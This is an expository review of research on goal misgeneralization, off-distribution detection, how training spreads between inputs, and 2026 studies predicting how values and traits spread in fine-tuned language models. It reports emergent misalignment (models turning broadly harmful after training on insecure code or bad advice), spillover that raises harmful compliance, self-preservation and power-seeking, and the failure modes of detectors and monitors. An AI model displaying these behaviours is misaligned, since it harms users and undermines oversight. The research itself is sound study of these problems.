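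Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, consider an agent that can make irreparable mistakes and can ask a mentor what to do. The agent works out which action it would take, finds the most similar past situation in which the mentor took that action, and asks for help if the distance to that situation exceeds a threshold. Plaut and colleagues prove that, with the right measure of similarity and under certain assumptions, the agent's average performance approaches the mentor's while the share of steps on which it asks falls towards zero.

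The assumption that concerns similarity is called local generalization. If m(s) is the mentor's action in situation s, and μ(s, action) is the chance that an action there avoids disaster, then for any two situations s and s′

|μ(s, m(s)) − μ(s, m(s′))| ≤ L × distance(s, s′)

for some fixed number L. In other words, borrowing the right action from a nearby situation can do only a little harm. Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots on an X-ray. A spot of 3 mm and one of 3.1 mm probably carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, a distance based on size alone would break the assumption, and a better encoding would place the two spots far apart.

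The moved coin breaks the inequality in the same way if the encoding leaves out the coin. Suppose two levels have the same layout, but the coin is on a ledge above the agent in one and at the right-hand end in the other. The mentor would jump in the first and keep running in the second. With the coin left out of the encoding, the distance between the two situations is zero, so the inequality requires the two actions to be equally good, and they aren't. The theorem therefore applies only once someone has found an encoding that captures what matters.

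The bound on the number of questions also depends on the number of features. With n features and T steps, it grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Ignoring constant factors, a million steps allow 100,000 questions when n is 2 and about 930,000 when n is 100. The share of steps that involve a question still approaches zero as T grows, but with many features it falls so slowly that the guarantee would be of little practical use.

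Researchers on "learning to defer" study when a model should hand a decision to a person. According to the survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), the best rule depends on how well the expert would do as well as on the model's uncertainty, so it does not always defer where the model is most uncertain. Suppose a model is right 55% of the time on one kind of case and the expert 50%, while on another kind the model is right 80% of the time and the expert 99%. The model should defer on the second kind, though it is less certain about the first. Mou and Wynn point out in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) that most earlier methods treated the expert's reliability as constant. Their method uses the expert's recent results to predict lapses from causes such as fatigue.

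According to the survey, help is most useful before an agent takes a step it can't reverse. By this standard, the CoinRun agent that asked for help at the far right wall asked at the wrong time. Better timing requires estimating how likely the agent is to go wrong without help, and neither confidence nor distance has been a reliable way to estimate this for goal misgeneralization.

### Is the detector blind to the difference?

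The conclusion of Trinh and colleagues suggests a general argument against using a model's own representation to answer the goal question. Training preserves the features that help to earn reward. The model never had to distinguish the proxy goal from the intended goal to earn reward, because both led to the same behaviour in training. Its representation may therefore omit the difference between the two goals, in which case a detector that reads only the representation can't tell them apart.

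The last step is sound because if two inputs produce identical activations, any score computed from those activations will also be identical. The premises about training are less certain.

Networks often keep features they don't rely on. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained a classifier to tell waterbirds from landbirds on pictures that showed every waterbird over water and every landbird over land. When they swapped the backgrounds, its accuracy on the worst group of pictures was only 38.4%, so it was relying heavily on the background. When they put the birds on a plain grey background, its accuracy was 94%, nearly as high as for a network trained on such pictures, so it had also learned to recognize the birds, even though the background was enough to tell the training pictures apart.

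That network had already been trained on ImageNet and may have learned about birds there. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained networks from scratch on pictures with two halves. The top half always showed a 0 or a 1, and the bottom half showed a harder pair of categories, such as coats and dresses. Either half was enough to predict the label perfectly. When the halves conflicted, the networks based their predictions on the top half, and their accuracy on the worst group was 0%. But a simple classifier applied to their activations could still identify the bottom half accurately when it showed digits or clothes. It failed when the bottom half showed cars and trucks, which are much harder to recognize than a 0 or a 1.

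A network is most likely to omit a feature when an easier one predicts the reward perfectly. CoinRun appears to meet both conditions, since the coin was always at the right-hand end and running right is easy. *Freeze then Train* (2022) gives a related theoretical result, that standard training learns the intended feature well only if it predicts the label with much less noise than the spurious one does.

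Some evidence nevertheless suggests that CoinRun agents represent the coin. *Understanding RL Vision* examined an agent trained on the original game. It found that a direction in the third of the agent's five convolutional layers (which scan the image for patterns) responded to coins. The agent also estimated its chance of finishing the level, and coins raised this estimate. At one point, the estimate rose from 95% to 98% because the agent mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin.

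Langosco and colleagues have evidence from behaviour that the coin had some influence on their agent. They used an invisible coin to work out how often an agent that ignored the coin completely would miss it, and their agent missed visible coins less often.

These findings are compatible with those of Trinh and colleagues, who read the penultimate layer. A network could detect coins in a middle layer and discard most of that information before the end, because it isn't needed to choose an action. The yellow-brown shape was also next to a wall. If the network detects coins partly by the wall beside them, it may respond weakly to a coin in the open. The claim that the CoinRun network "doesn't represent the coin at all" is therefore probably too strong, but a detector that reads only the penultimate layer may still miss the coin.

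The other premise is that nothing in training required the distinguishing feature. By definition, telling the two goals apart earned no extra reward, but the feature may have been useful for something else. For example, a delivery robot might train in a place where customers always wait at their front doors. It could learn to go to the door instead of to the customer, but it would still need to detect people to avoid running into them. The robot's activations would then show when the customer was standing somewhere else.

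More capable models should need more such features. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes an agent that answers questions about the weather from a report. If the wind measurement becomes unreliable, an agent that can cope with any change in its situation will stop repeating the report and infer the wind from the other measurements. This requires it to represent the fault in some form. Large models pretrained on broad text or image data probably also represent many things that their later training never rewarded, as the bird classifier suggests.

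For such models the argument from omission is much weaker. But a large model represents so many features that the one separating the two goals may contribute very little to any distance between situations. Kirichenko and colleagues could identify the bottom half of their pictures only because they had labelled examples in which the two halves conflicted. A tester who had such examples for an agent's goals would already know which situations were dangerous, and could train the agent on them.

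### Reading another model's representation

A detector could use the activations of a large vision model instead of those of the model it monitors. The vision model would almost certainly represent coins, which avoids the omission, but Li and colleagues' results suggest that this isn't enough. They tested DINOv2, which was trained on a vast number of internet images. On a difficult set of foreign images, its irreducible error was still above 5%, and the best existing detector did considerably worse than the oracle. Choosing the relevant directions closed much of that gap, but this again required examples of the foreign images.

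A separate model can also wrongly classify a new situation as familiar. In the forum discussion *Is there a ML agent that abandons it's utility function out-of-distribution*, one participant proposed shutting a robot down whenever an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct ordinary inputs, could not compress what the robot saw. A factory robot that opened an emergency exit onto daylight would then shut down. Another participant replied that a new machine with its own AI might look enough like the old machines to compress well, even though the robot had never learned how to behave around it.

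In CoinRun, the reference policy that read images could tell when a coin was present, and it learned from rewards on levels with moved coins that this mattered. Deep SVDD read the same images without those rewards and did no better than asking at random. A large vision model would make the coin easier to find, but its activations would also register new wallpaper, monsters and terrain, and wouldn't indicate that only the coin's position separates the two goals. It might also miss patterns that the agent relies on but people don't notice, like those in the relabelled photographs of Ilyas and colleagues.

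## Similarity as shown by how training spreads

Distances between activations depend on which activations are counted and how they are weighted. Learner-relative similarity depends on how much training on one input changes the model's behaviour on another. If training on one CoinRun level changes how an agent plays a second, the two levels are similar for that agent, however different they look to a person. The model's learning determines the respects in which inputs must be alike to count as similar, so nobody has to choose them in advance.

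### Gradients and kernels

A network's output depends on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The gradient for an input lists how much the output would change if each parameter rose slightly. A training step on that input moves the parameters with large entries the most, which also changes the output for any other input that relies on the same parameters.

Charpiat, Girard and colleagues (2021), in *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective*, turned this into a measure. Suppose a training step raises the output for input x by a small amount ε. The output for another input, x′, then changes by about

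ε × (g(x) · g(x′)) / (g(x) · g(x))

Here g(x) is the gradient for x, and the dot is the inner product, which multiplies matching entries and adds the results. The influence between two inputs can differ by direction even though their inner product is the same both ways. For example, in a network with only two parameters, the gradients might be (2, 0) for x and (1, 1) for x′, which gives an inner product of 2. Raising the output for x by 1 then raises the output for x′ by 2/4 = 0.5, while raising the output for x′ by 1 raises the output for x by 2/2 = 1.

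In a simple network, each entry in the gradient is an activation multiplied by the receiving neuron's effect on the output. The measure therefore gives little weight to activations that feed only neurons with little effect on the output. The Mahalanobis distance can't do this, which is why irrelevant activations could outweigh the ones that represented the coin.

A function that gives every pair of inputs a number of this kind is called a kernel. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, showed that a network trained in very small steps follows the kernel formed by the inner products of its gradients. For a squared-error objective, the output for x changes at the rate

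−(1/N) Σ K(x, xᵢ) × error(xᵢ)

where K is the kernel and the sum runs over the N training examples. They also proved that the kernel stays constant during training if the layers are infinitely wide. For such a network, one could calculate every similarity before training started and work out from them what the network would learn.

The formula multiplies similarity, which determines how widely a correction spreads, by error, which determines how large the correction is. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) separates the two in much the same way for single training steps. A CoinRun agent that already reaches the coin on every training level has little left to correct, so training on more levels of the same kind would probably not change what it does elsewhere.

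### Where the theory stops describing real networks

The kernels of real networks, which have finite width, change during training. In *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) tracked the kernels of image classifiers and found that they changed rapidly at first. After three or four passes through the data, the kernels performed about three times better than the initial ones because they reflected useful features learned from the data.

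In *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022) compared a network trained to tell dogs from horses with two fixed neural tangent kernels (NTKs). They estimated that ten times as much data would cut error by about 51% for the network, 39% for the infinite-width kernel, and 35% for the kernel computed from the network's starting gradients. The network's kernel also kept improving through most of training. St-Arnaud (2025), in *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, disputes some standard criticisms of NTK theory, but those criticisms concern networks of unlimited width or depth.

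The theory works better when training starts from a capable model and changes it only a little. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, added a penalty for moving the parameters away from their pretrained values. They proved that the penalty limits the gap between the fine-tuned model and its kernel approximation, though too strong a penalty can make the model worse at its new task. Without the penalty, the approximation sometimes fails. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) reports that a language model's kernel changes mostly in size during fine-tuning, while its direction stays stable.

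How similar two inputs are to a learner depends partly on its training. Two inputs whose gradients mostly overlap at the start may have little overlap later. Gradients taken from a finished agent predict the effect of the next training step, but they don't show how the effects of earlier steps spread.

### Mazes with coloured shapes

Brown and Young used behaviour instead of gradients to measure how training spreads. Their agents moved through 8 by 8 mazes towards an object with a colour (black, red or blue) and a shape (cross, diamond, plus or ring). Reaching the object earned 1 point and ended the run, and each step before that subtracted 0.1. Twelve agents each learned to seek one object, and 96 copies of these agents then learned to seek a second. Another 190 agents, bringing the total to 298, trained in mazes that also contained distractors, which were objects that earned no points.

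The researchers then placed each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first, if either. They used 276 pairs of objects, with 100 runs for each pair. Some of the objects were green or had shapes that no agent had trained to seek.

Training had not rewarded the agents for choosing consistently among these pairs, so their choices could have been erratic. For each agent, Brown and Young used three quarters of the pairs to give every object a score, similar to a chess rating. The scores predicted which object the agent would favour in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. The agents' preferences were mostly coherent, even for objects they had never seen.

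Shape generally affected the agents' preferences more than colour did. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects. But an agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds, so the strength of individual features matters too. Crosses had the strongest effect and black the weakest, perhaps because the maze walls were also black.

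### A formula for the spread of value

Brown and Young explain these preferences with a small model. It represents an object as a list of ten numbers, one for each of four colours and six shapes. Each number is 1 if the object has that feature and 0 if it doesn't. The value of an object o to an agent is o · Sw, where w is a list of ten latent variables that change during training and S is a fixed table that determines how those variables affect the value of each feature.

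Policy gradient methods train an agent by adjusting its parameters in the direction that increases reward. The model imitates this with its ten latent variables in place of the network's 4.8 million parameters, so Brown and Young call it the latent policy gradient model. It adjusts w to make the agent more likely to choose its training goal, until the goal's value reaches a target, 1/τ. If the latent variables start at zero, training on goal g gives another object o the value

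(1/τ) × (o · SSᵀg) / (g · SSᵀg)

SSᵀ is S multiplied by its transpose (S with its rows and columns swapped). It has an entry for every pair of features, and o · SSᵀg adds up the entries that pair a feature of o with a feature of g. The fraction has the same form as the one Charpiat and colleagues use, and SSᵀ is in effect the model's kernel. This kernel stays constant because values depend linearly on w.

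For example, suppose a shared shape counts 4, a shared colour counts 1, and different features have no effect on each other. A red cross compared with itself scores 4 + 1 = 5. A blue cross shares only the shape and scores 4, so training on a red cross gives the blue cross 4/5 of the red cross's value. A red ring shares only the colour and gets 1/5.

The model turns values into choice probabilities by giving each object a weight of e^value and "neither" a weight of 1. Brown and Young's fitted τ was 0.698, so the target value is about 1.43, the blue cross has a value of 1.15, and the red ring has a value of 0.29. In a maze with both objects, the agent would reach the blue cross first in about 57% of runs, the red ring first in 24%, and neither in 18%.

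SSᵀ is symmetric, so the inner product of a red cross and a red diamond is the same in either order. But the transferred value also depends on the goal's inner product with itself. In the table that Brown and Young fitted to their agents, the inner product of the two objects is 3.66, while that of the red cross with itself is 12.57 and that of the red diamond with itself is 8.72. If values start at zero, training on a red cross gives a red diamond 29% of the goal's value, while training on a red diamond gives a red cross 42%. The comparison depends on its direction, as it did in the human judgements that Tversky collected.

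### Earlier goals persist

Agents trained in two stages kept some of their preferences from the first stage. An agent trained to seek a blue diamond and then a red cross still valued blue objects and diamonds more than an agent trained only on the red cross did. When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature, and the agent learned less about the new feature. For example, an agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross valued red more than it had after the first stage, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross did.

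The model explains both effects. In the example with weights of 4 and 1, training on a red cross gives "cross" 0.8 of the target value and "red" 0.2. If the second goal is a blue ring, the second stage leaves those values unchanged. If the second goal is a red ring, it starts with 0.2 from being red, and training adds the other 0.8, four fifths of it to "ring" and one fifth to "red".

| Training | Value of "red" | Value of "cross" | Value of "ring" |
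|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Red ring only | 0.20 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Red cross, then red ring | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Red ring, then red cross | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.80 |

The last two agents trained on the same goals in a different order, but they would have opposite preferences between a blue cross and a blue ring. Brown and Young found that order mattered when goals shared a feature, and saw no strong effect when the goals didn't.

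To find out how much the history contributes, they compared how far different versions of the model were from predicting the real choices. The table gives this error as a KL divergence, which is zero for perfect predictions.

| Version | Error when fitted to all agents | Error on two-stage agents when fitted only to one-stage agents |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.151 | 0.185 |
| Ignores the order of the stages | 0.153 | 0.202 |
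| No effects between different features | 0.177 | 0.207 |
| Counts only the last stage | 0.204 | 0.264 |
| Gives every outcome the same probability | 0.368 | 0.378 |

The second column of errors is the more impressive result because the model predicted the effects of a kind of training it had not been fitted to. The full model and the version that counts only the last stage are the same for agents with one stage, so the difference between 0.185 and 0.264 comes from including the first stage. Order made a much smaller difference than the earlier goals themselves.

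An off-distribution test for such an agent has to compare a new situation with all of the agent's training, including stages that its current developers may consider finished. A blue diamond would be unlike anything the first agent above saw in its second stage of training, but the agent would still be inclined to seek it.

For models pretrained on huge datasets, even a complete record of the training data may not be enough to judge whether an input is off-distribution. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2025) studied image classifiers that were pretrained to match web images with captions. After fine-tuning on some styles of picture, such as sketches and product photographs, the classifiers had to label pictures in another style. The similarity between a test picture and its nearest neighbour in the pretraining data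 predicted accuracy only weakly. How closely the model matched the picture with its correct label before fine-tuning predicted accuracy much better. Accuracy was close to zero for some poorly matched pictures and nearly perfect for well-matched ones.

This suggests that what a model learned from similar data matters more than whether it was trained on such data. But calculating the score requires the correct label, so a detector couldn't use it on a new picture. The score also comes close to measuring whether the model could already give the right answer, which makes its success less surprising. The study measured accuracy, so it is evidence about performance and only indirectly about goals.

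### How far one agent's similarities apply to another

Brown and Young fitted a single SSᵀ to all 298 agents, each with its own random seed, the number that sets a network's starting parameters and other random choices. An earlier experiment by Langosco and colleagues gives reason to doubt that all agents share the same similarities. They trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem, and it generally went to the gem. Its choice seemed to depend more on colour than shape, the opposite of what Brown and Young generally found.

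Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents in a simpler version of that maze. Most went to the yellow gem when the other object was a red line. When the line was green, many went to it and others still preferred the gem, although the agents differed only in their random seeds. Most agents kept their skill at navigating.

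The likely explanation is how computers store colours. A yellow pixel has high values in the red and green channels and a low value in the blue, so an agent can find a yellow line using either red or green. Only an agent that relies on green will also respond to a green line. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek made the background black and offered the agents a red line and a green line, the preferences split roughly evenly. An agent's preference between these lines accounted for 56% of the variation in its preference between the yellow gem and the red line.

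So an apparent preference for shape or colour was often a preference for one channel. Some of these agents treated a green line as nearly the same thing as the goal, even though people see yellow and green as different colours. Among 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one both strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line and remained highly capable.

Brown and Young trained only one agent for each sequence of goals, so they can't say how much a new seed would change any particular agent. They note that using many sequences partly makes up for this, because each feature appears in many combinations. The matrix's good fit supports using it to describe this population of agents, but a developer usually has to predict the behaviour of one model. Brown and Young also used only one network architecture, one training algorithm, one kind of maze, and objects whose features were easy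 to list.

The largest limitation is that the researchers fitted the matrix to the agents' choices in unfamiliar situations, which took many off-distribution tests. The model correctly predicted the preferred object in 88% of pairs, or 79% when the researchers considered only the balance between the two objects and left out runs that reached neither. It also successfully predicted two-stage agents, which shows that off-distribution tests can be useful beyond the agents that took them, but the second stage introduced no new kinds of feature.

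The same reasoning applies to CoinRun. Suppose "right-hand end" counts 4 and "coin" counts 1. Training with the coin always at the right-hand end then gives the end alone 4/5 of the goal's value and the coin alone 1/5, so the agent should run past a moved coin. A developer who wanted the agent to collect coins could treat this prediction as a warning. Closeness to training would not be a warning by itself, because a right-hand end with no coin is close to training for this agent, and the agent goes there by mistake.

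Finding the weights of 4 and 1 would require tests that separated the coin from the end of the level. The measure therefore saves work only when weights found for some agents or situations hold for others.

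## Which measures predict how values spread in language models

Brown and Young had to test hundreds of small agents before they could describe how value spreads from one object to another. Developers of language models have a similar problem on a larger scale, because they want to know how training a model on one kind of text will change its answers to quite different questions, preferably before they train it.

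Much of the recent work on how values spread follows a discovery by Jan Betley and colleagues. They fine-tuned a language model to complete code in ways that left security holes, and its answers to unrelated questions became harmful too. Broad bad behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrowly harmful examples is called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai et al., 2026) describes the discovery as an accident. Other researchers have since produced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless tips on extreme sports. In one medical example, a user asks whether a new exercise routine affects blood donation, and the assistant wrongly answers that it rules out donating for at least six months. Even a dataset of unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, can have this effect.

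Emergent misalignment differs from the moved coin in CoinRun because the training data are bad, whereas CoinRun's reward was correct. But in both cases, several goals fit the training data. "Write insecure code" and "harm the user" both fit the code examples, but they lead to different answers when someone asks about medicine. How far the harm spreads depends on which new questions are similar, for that model, to the ones in training.

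Five studies published between August and November 2026 tried to predict how values spread in language models. They differ in what they compare: prompts, values, character traits, domains of advice, or a dataset and a type of failure.

### Prompts near the harmful data

Li and colleagues compared prompts by a form of representation-space similarity. They collected 822 prompts that people had sent to chatbots, keeping only those that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. They ran each prompt through a model before fine-tuning it and recorded the activations in a middle layer. They also averaged the activations for the harmful training prompts, which gave a central point, or centroid. The distance of a prompt from the training data was

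distance = 1 − cos(z, μ)

where z is the list of activations for the prompt, μ is the centroid, and cos is the cosine of the angle between them. The distance is zero when the two point in the same direction.

The researchers then fine-tuned the model on the harmful data and had it answer all the prompts. Another model graded each answer from 0 (harmless) to 100 (clearly evil). The researchers sorted the prompts by distance, divided them into groups of up to 20, and averaged the grades in each group. Over 12 combinations of model and dataset, the Spearman correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73, so prompts nearer the training data tended to get more harmful answers. Before fine-tuning, the average correlation was −0.07.

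Grouping the prompts makes the correlation stronger because averaging 20 grades removes most of the randomness in individual answers. If that randomness is independent from prompt to prompt, a correlation of about −0.23 for single prompts would become −0.73 for groups of 20. The result therefore supports predictions about sets of prompts much better than predictions about one prompt.

The researchers also reported the layer with the best correlation in each case. Nobody could choose that layer without already having some of the results, so −0.73 overstates how well distance predicts harmfulness. It probably does so only slightly, since the two were negatively correlated across many layers.

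The type of distance can matter more. With straight-line distance instead of the cosine, the correlation for one model, Gemma, changed sign after training on insecure code. Gemma's activations for different prompts pointed in nearly the same direction but varied greatly in length, so straight-line distance mostly measured length. The prompts with longer activations happened to get worse answers.

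Another possible explanation for the main result is that some prompts leave more room for a harmful answer. For example, a request for advice allows a wider range of answers than a request to translate a sentence. Open-ended prompts were closer to the three advice datasets, so this could explain part of the correlation for those datasets. They were not closer to the insecure code dataset, but distance still predicted harmfulness for it.

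Some researchers explain emergent misalignment as the model taking on an evil character. Li and colleagues tested this by comparing fine-tuned models with models instructed to be evil or shown eight evil answers. On a larger, unfiltered set of prompts, the correlation averaged −0.75 for the fine-tuned models, −0.08 for the instructed ones and +0.43 for those shown examples. Results for the instructed models varied widely, with −0.66 in one and +0.69 in another. Still, only fine-tuning consistently concentrated the harm near the training data, which a complete change of character would not explain.

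### Advice, code and rewording

Li and colleagues found that rewriting datasets in another format while keeping the content cut the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average. A medical question about donating blood became a request to write a program that checks whether someone is eligible, and insecure code became conversations in which the assistant recommends the same insecure methods. A person would probably judge the original and rewritten datasets similar because they contain the same bad advice. The advice format, which is closer to the format of the test questions, was more harmful.

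Format also affected how fine-tuning changed the models' activations. An earlier study had found that models trained on different harmful datasets shared a "misalignment direction", a pattern of activations that separates their harmful answers from their harmless ones. Li and colleagues found that the directions for medical and financial advice were similar (average cosine 0.77), but those for medical advice and insecure code were almost unrelated (−0.04). A model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Removing its own direction from its activations reduced this to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction raised it to 15.3%. A detector built around one dataset's direction could therefore fail on another, or give the wrong sign.

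Plain distance no longer predicted harmfulness well when the researchers changed the wording of questions but not their meaning. They took eight standard test questions and added a few random tokens (short pieces of text) to the end of each, in 200 different ways. The harmfulness of the answers varied by an average of 51 to 74 points on the 100-point scale, depending on the model. Its correlation with distance from the training data was between −0.12 and −0.06 in the three cases they tested, and between −0.23 and +0.07 when they paraphrased the questions.

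A single distance records how far a prompt lies from the training data but not in which direction. The researchers therefore fitted a list of weights v to the answers that each fine-tuned model had given to the 822 prompts, and scored a reworded question by

(z − μ) · v

This weighted measure correlated with harmfulness at 0.53 to 0.75 for the random additions and 0.33 to 0.42 for paraphrases. The improvement suggests that the activations contain useful information that plain distance leaves out. But finding the weights requires the fine-tuned model's answers to hundreds of prompts, so nobody can use the measure before training. Fitting the weights also means choosing the respects of similarity to match known results, as Lewis did for counterfactuals, although these weights carried over to new wordings.

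### Values that read alike

*Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) compared values instead of prompts. Its 66 values come from the constitution that Anthropic, an AI company, wrote to describe how its models should behave. They include giving honest feedback on creative work, avoiding unsolicited moralizing, and respecting a user's chosen approach after voicing concerns. The researchers trained separate copies of four base models to follow one value each, then measured how the training changed each copy's adherence to the other values.

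They trained models with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which teaches a model to imitate example answers, and direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of answers to make the better one more likely. They had enough data to use both methods for 49 of the values. Each of the 11,188 test scenarios forced a model to choose between two values.

If a is a model's average adherence to a value before training and a′ is its adherence afterwards, on a scale from 0 to 1, the transfer score is

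(a′ − a) / (1 − a) if adherence rises, and (a′ − a) / a if it falls.

A model that rises from 0.6 to 0.8 scores 0.5 because it has closed half the remaining gap to 1, while one that falls from 0.6 to 0.3 scores −0.5 because it has lost half its starting value. With 49 trained values and 66 tested ones, each combination of model and method gives a table of 3,234 scores.

Liu and colleagues then tested which measure of similarity between two values best predicts these transfer scores. The measure that takes the least compute compares written descriptions of the values. A separate network turns each description into a list of numbers, and the similarity is the cosine between the two lists. Its correlation with the transfer scores was 0.05, which is almost no relationship.

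Measures based on the model's activations did much better. One used each value's persona vector, which is the difference between the model's average activations on answers that follow the value and on answers that go against it. Another used gradients to estimate the direction in which training on pairs of these answers would push the activations, so it is close to learner-relative similarity. The best activation-based measures reached 0.45. Comparing the texts of the answers with the same separate network also clearly improved on comparing descriptions. How a model acts when it follows a value therefore seems to matter a lot, and a one-line description leaves most of that out.

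The persona vectors also predicted how well a model keeps to its values after an answer that violates them, a result the researchers had not used to choose the vectors. They trained copies of one model on 64 different sets of six values, then inserted a violating answer into the conversation and tested each copy. Copies kept to their values better when the persona vectors within their set were more similar, with a correlation of 0.43. The correlation with the similarity of the written descriptions was only 0.12, which could easily be chance.

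### Trying the same training on another model

Running the same training on a different model takes more compute, but it can also predict the effect of training. Liu and colleagues' tables of transfer scores correlated at between 0.87 and 0.94 across models trained by the same method, far higher than 0.45, even when one model was about four times the size of the other. A developer could learn a lot about a large model by first training a small one.

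The agreement fell to between 0.58 and 0.69 when one table came from SFT and the other from DPO. The two methods used different training data, which may explain part of the drop. Either way, how similar two values are for a model depends on how the model is trained on them.

In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion with 24 traits, including narcissism, cooperation, sycophancy and care for the user. They strengthened one trait at a time in three models and measured the change in every other trait, which they call spillover. Their methods included SFT on 50 example answers, a system prompt (a standing instruction to show the trait), and reinforcement learning with GRPO, which rewarded answers according to how strongly another model judged them to show the trait. The table shows how well several predictors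 correlate with the spillover from SFT.

| Predictor of the spillover from SFT | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|
| The same SFT on the other models | 0.71 |
| A system prompt for the trait, on the same model | 0.58 |
| Average effect of training on other traits | 0.58 |
| Reinforcement learning for the trait, on the same model | 0.42 |
| Best forecasts by Claude Opus 5.5 | about 0.35 |
| Fine-tuning on neutral data | 0.34 |
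| Correlations between traits in people | 0.32 |
| The model's forecasts about itself | 0.24 |
| The mirrored effect | 0.18 |

The third predictor does not depend on which trait the researchers trained. For example, it predicts how training on cooperation changes narcissism by averaging the changes in narcissism after training on all the other traits. Hunter and colleagues call these general changes drift. In one model, Qwen3.5-9B, SFT tended to increase claims of sentience and compliance with harmful requests, and to reduce care for the user, almost regardless of which trait was trained. These changes closely matched the differences between Qwen3.5-9B and its base version, which had not yet been trained as an assistant. Fine-tuning may therefore undo part of that earlier training regardless of what the new data contain.

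Drift is a problem for any explanation of spillover in terms of similarity. A prediction from drift uses no information about how two traits are related, yet it does as well as one from a system prompt for the trained trait. The system prompt could still add something, because the two may capture different parts of the spillover. The 0.71 figure may also be partly due to drift that the models share. To show that similarity between traits matters, a measure has to improve on a prediction from drift, which a correlation alone doesn't show.

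System prompts have the advantage of requiring no training. In-context examples also require none, but they were much less reliable. Showing the model eight answers that displayed the trait predicted the spillover from SFT at 0.67 in the base version of Qwen3.5-9B, but only 0.16 in the assistant version.

### Forecasts from reading the data

The easiest way to forecast the spillover is to read the training data. Claude Opus 5.5 could read the definitions and questions for all 24 traits. Its forecasts correlated with the spillover at between 0.21 and 0.35, depending on which theory Hunter and colleagues told it to use. It did about as well with no theory as with the best one.

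Human psychology predicted the spread of values slightly less well, and some of its errors were serious. Cooperative people tend to be agreeable, but after SFT on cooperation, the models became less agreeable and more willing to comply with harmful requests. Their compliance rose by 0.84 standard deviations on a scale that the researchers adjusted to avoid compressing very high and very low grades. Training a model to claim sentience raised self-preservation by 1.10 standard deviations. Both changes appeared in all three models, though the study used only one training run for each trait, method and model.

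*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee et al., 2026) tests prediction with more than 5,000 questions, each about a particular model, dataset and type of failure, such as deception or sycophancy. Forecasters had to estimate the chance that fine-tuning the model on the dataset would increase the failure significantly and by more than harmless data would. Leading models that only read a sample of the data distinguished the cases where the failure emerged from the rest with AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.65. Models forecasting their own behaviour scored 0.45, slightly worse than guessing.

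The researchers then built a forecaster that combines four numbers: how often the failure emerged in earlier training runs, how strongly the data push towards that failure, how strongly they push towards any failure, and how often the model already failed that way. Language models examined the dataset to produce the second and third numbers. The forecaster reached 0.801 on new datasets and on models stronger than any it had learned from.

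A single AUROC can mislead. The past frequency of a failure alone scored 0.713, higher than any model that simply read the data. But this frequency is the same for every dataset, so a developer can't use it to judge which of two datasets is more likely to cause sycophancy. When Chen and colleagues calculated the AUROC within each type of failure, past frequency scored exactly 0.500, while a version that also used the data scored 0.800.

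The match between a dataset and a particular failure barely improved the forecast once the forecast included the dataset's strongest push towards any failure. The strength of that push had a correlation of 0.79 with the number of different failures that emerged. As with drift, the overall effect of the data mattered more than their similarity to the behaviour in question. Language models also made better forecasts when given results from weaker models trained on the same data. Their AUROC rose from 0.57–0.64 to 0.72–0.76, and the first result provided most of the gain.

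These results come from multiple-choice questions, which may not reflect how a model behaves in conversation. When the researchers used the forecasts to remove suspect examples from an ordinary dataset, models trained on the remaining examples usually did better on the multiple-choice questions, but the benefit in longer conversations was unclear.

### Effects that run mainly one way

The last row of the table above tests whether transfer is symmetric. The mirrored prediction assumes that training on trait A raises trait B by as much as training on B raises A. If that were true, developers could train a test model to be spiteful, see which useful traits became stronger, and treat those traits as risky to train. The mirrored prediction reached a correlation of 0.56 for reinforcement learning but only 0.18 for SFT.

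For some pairs of traits, the effect differed greatly between the two directions. Training for honesty and humility lowered narcissism by 0.59, but training for narcissism lowered honesty and humility by only 0.08. Training for spite raised power-seeking by 0.43, while training for power-seeking raised spite by 0.12. The maze agents and the people in Tversky's experiments also showed asymmetries, so a measure that gives the same value in both directions would be wrong in all three settings.

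Liu and colleagues calculated a ceiling for symmetric measures, the highest correlation that one of them could be expected to reach, and it averaged 0.89. The calculation would give a high number even if transfer between values had no symmetry, so this result does not show that transfer is nearly symmetric.

To find the ceiling, they averaged each transfer score with its mirror image and correlated the averages with the original scores. Each average contains half of the original score, so some correlation is guaranteed unless the mirrored scores tend to be opposites. If the scores in the two directions vary equally and have a correlation of r, the result is about

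√((1 + r) / 2)

A table with no symmetry (r = 0) would score √0.5, or about 0.71, so the useful part of the scale runs from there to 1. The formula is exact only for ordinary correlations, but it allows a rough comparison of the two studies.

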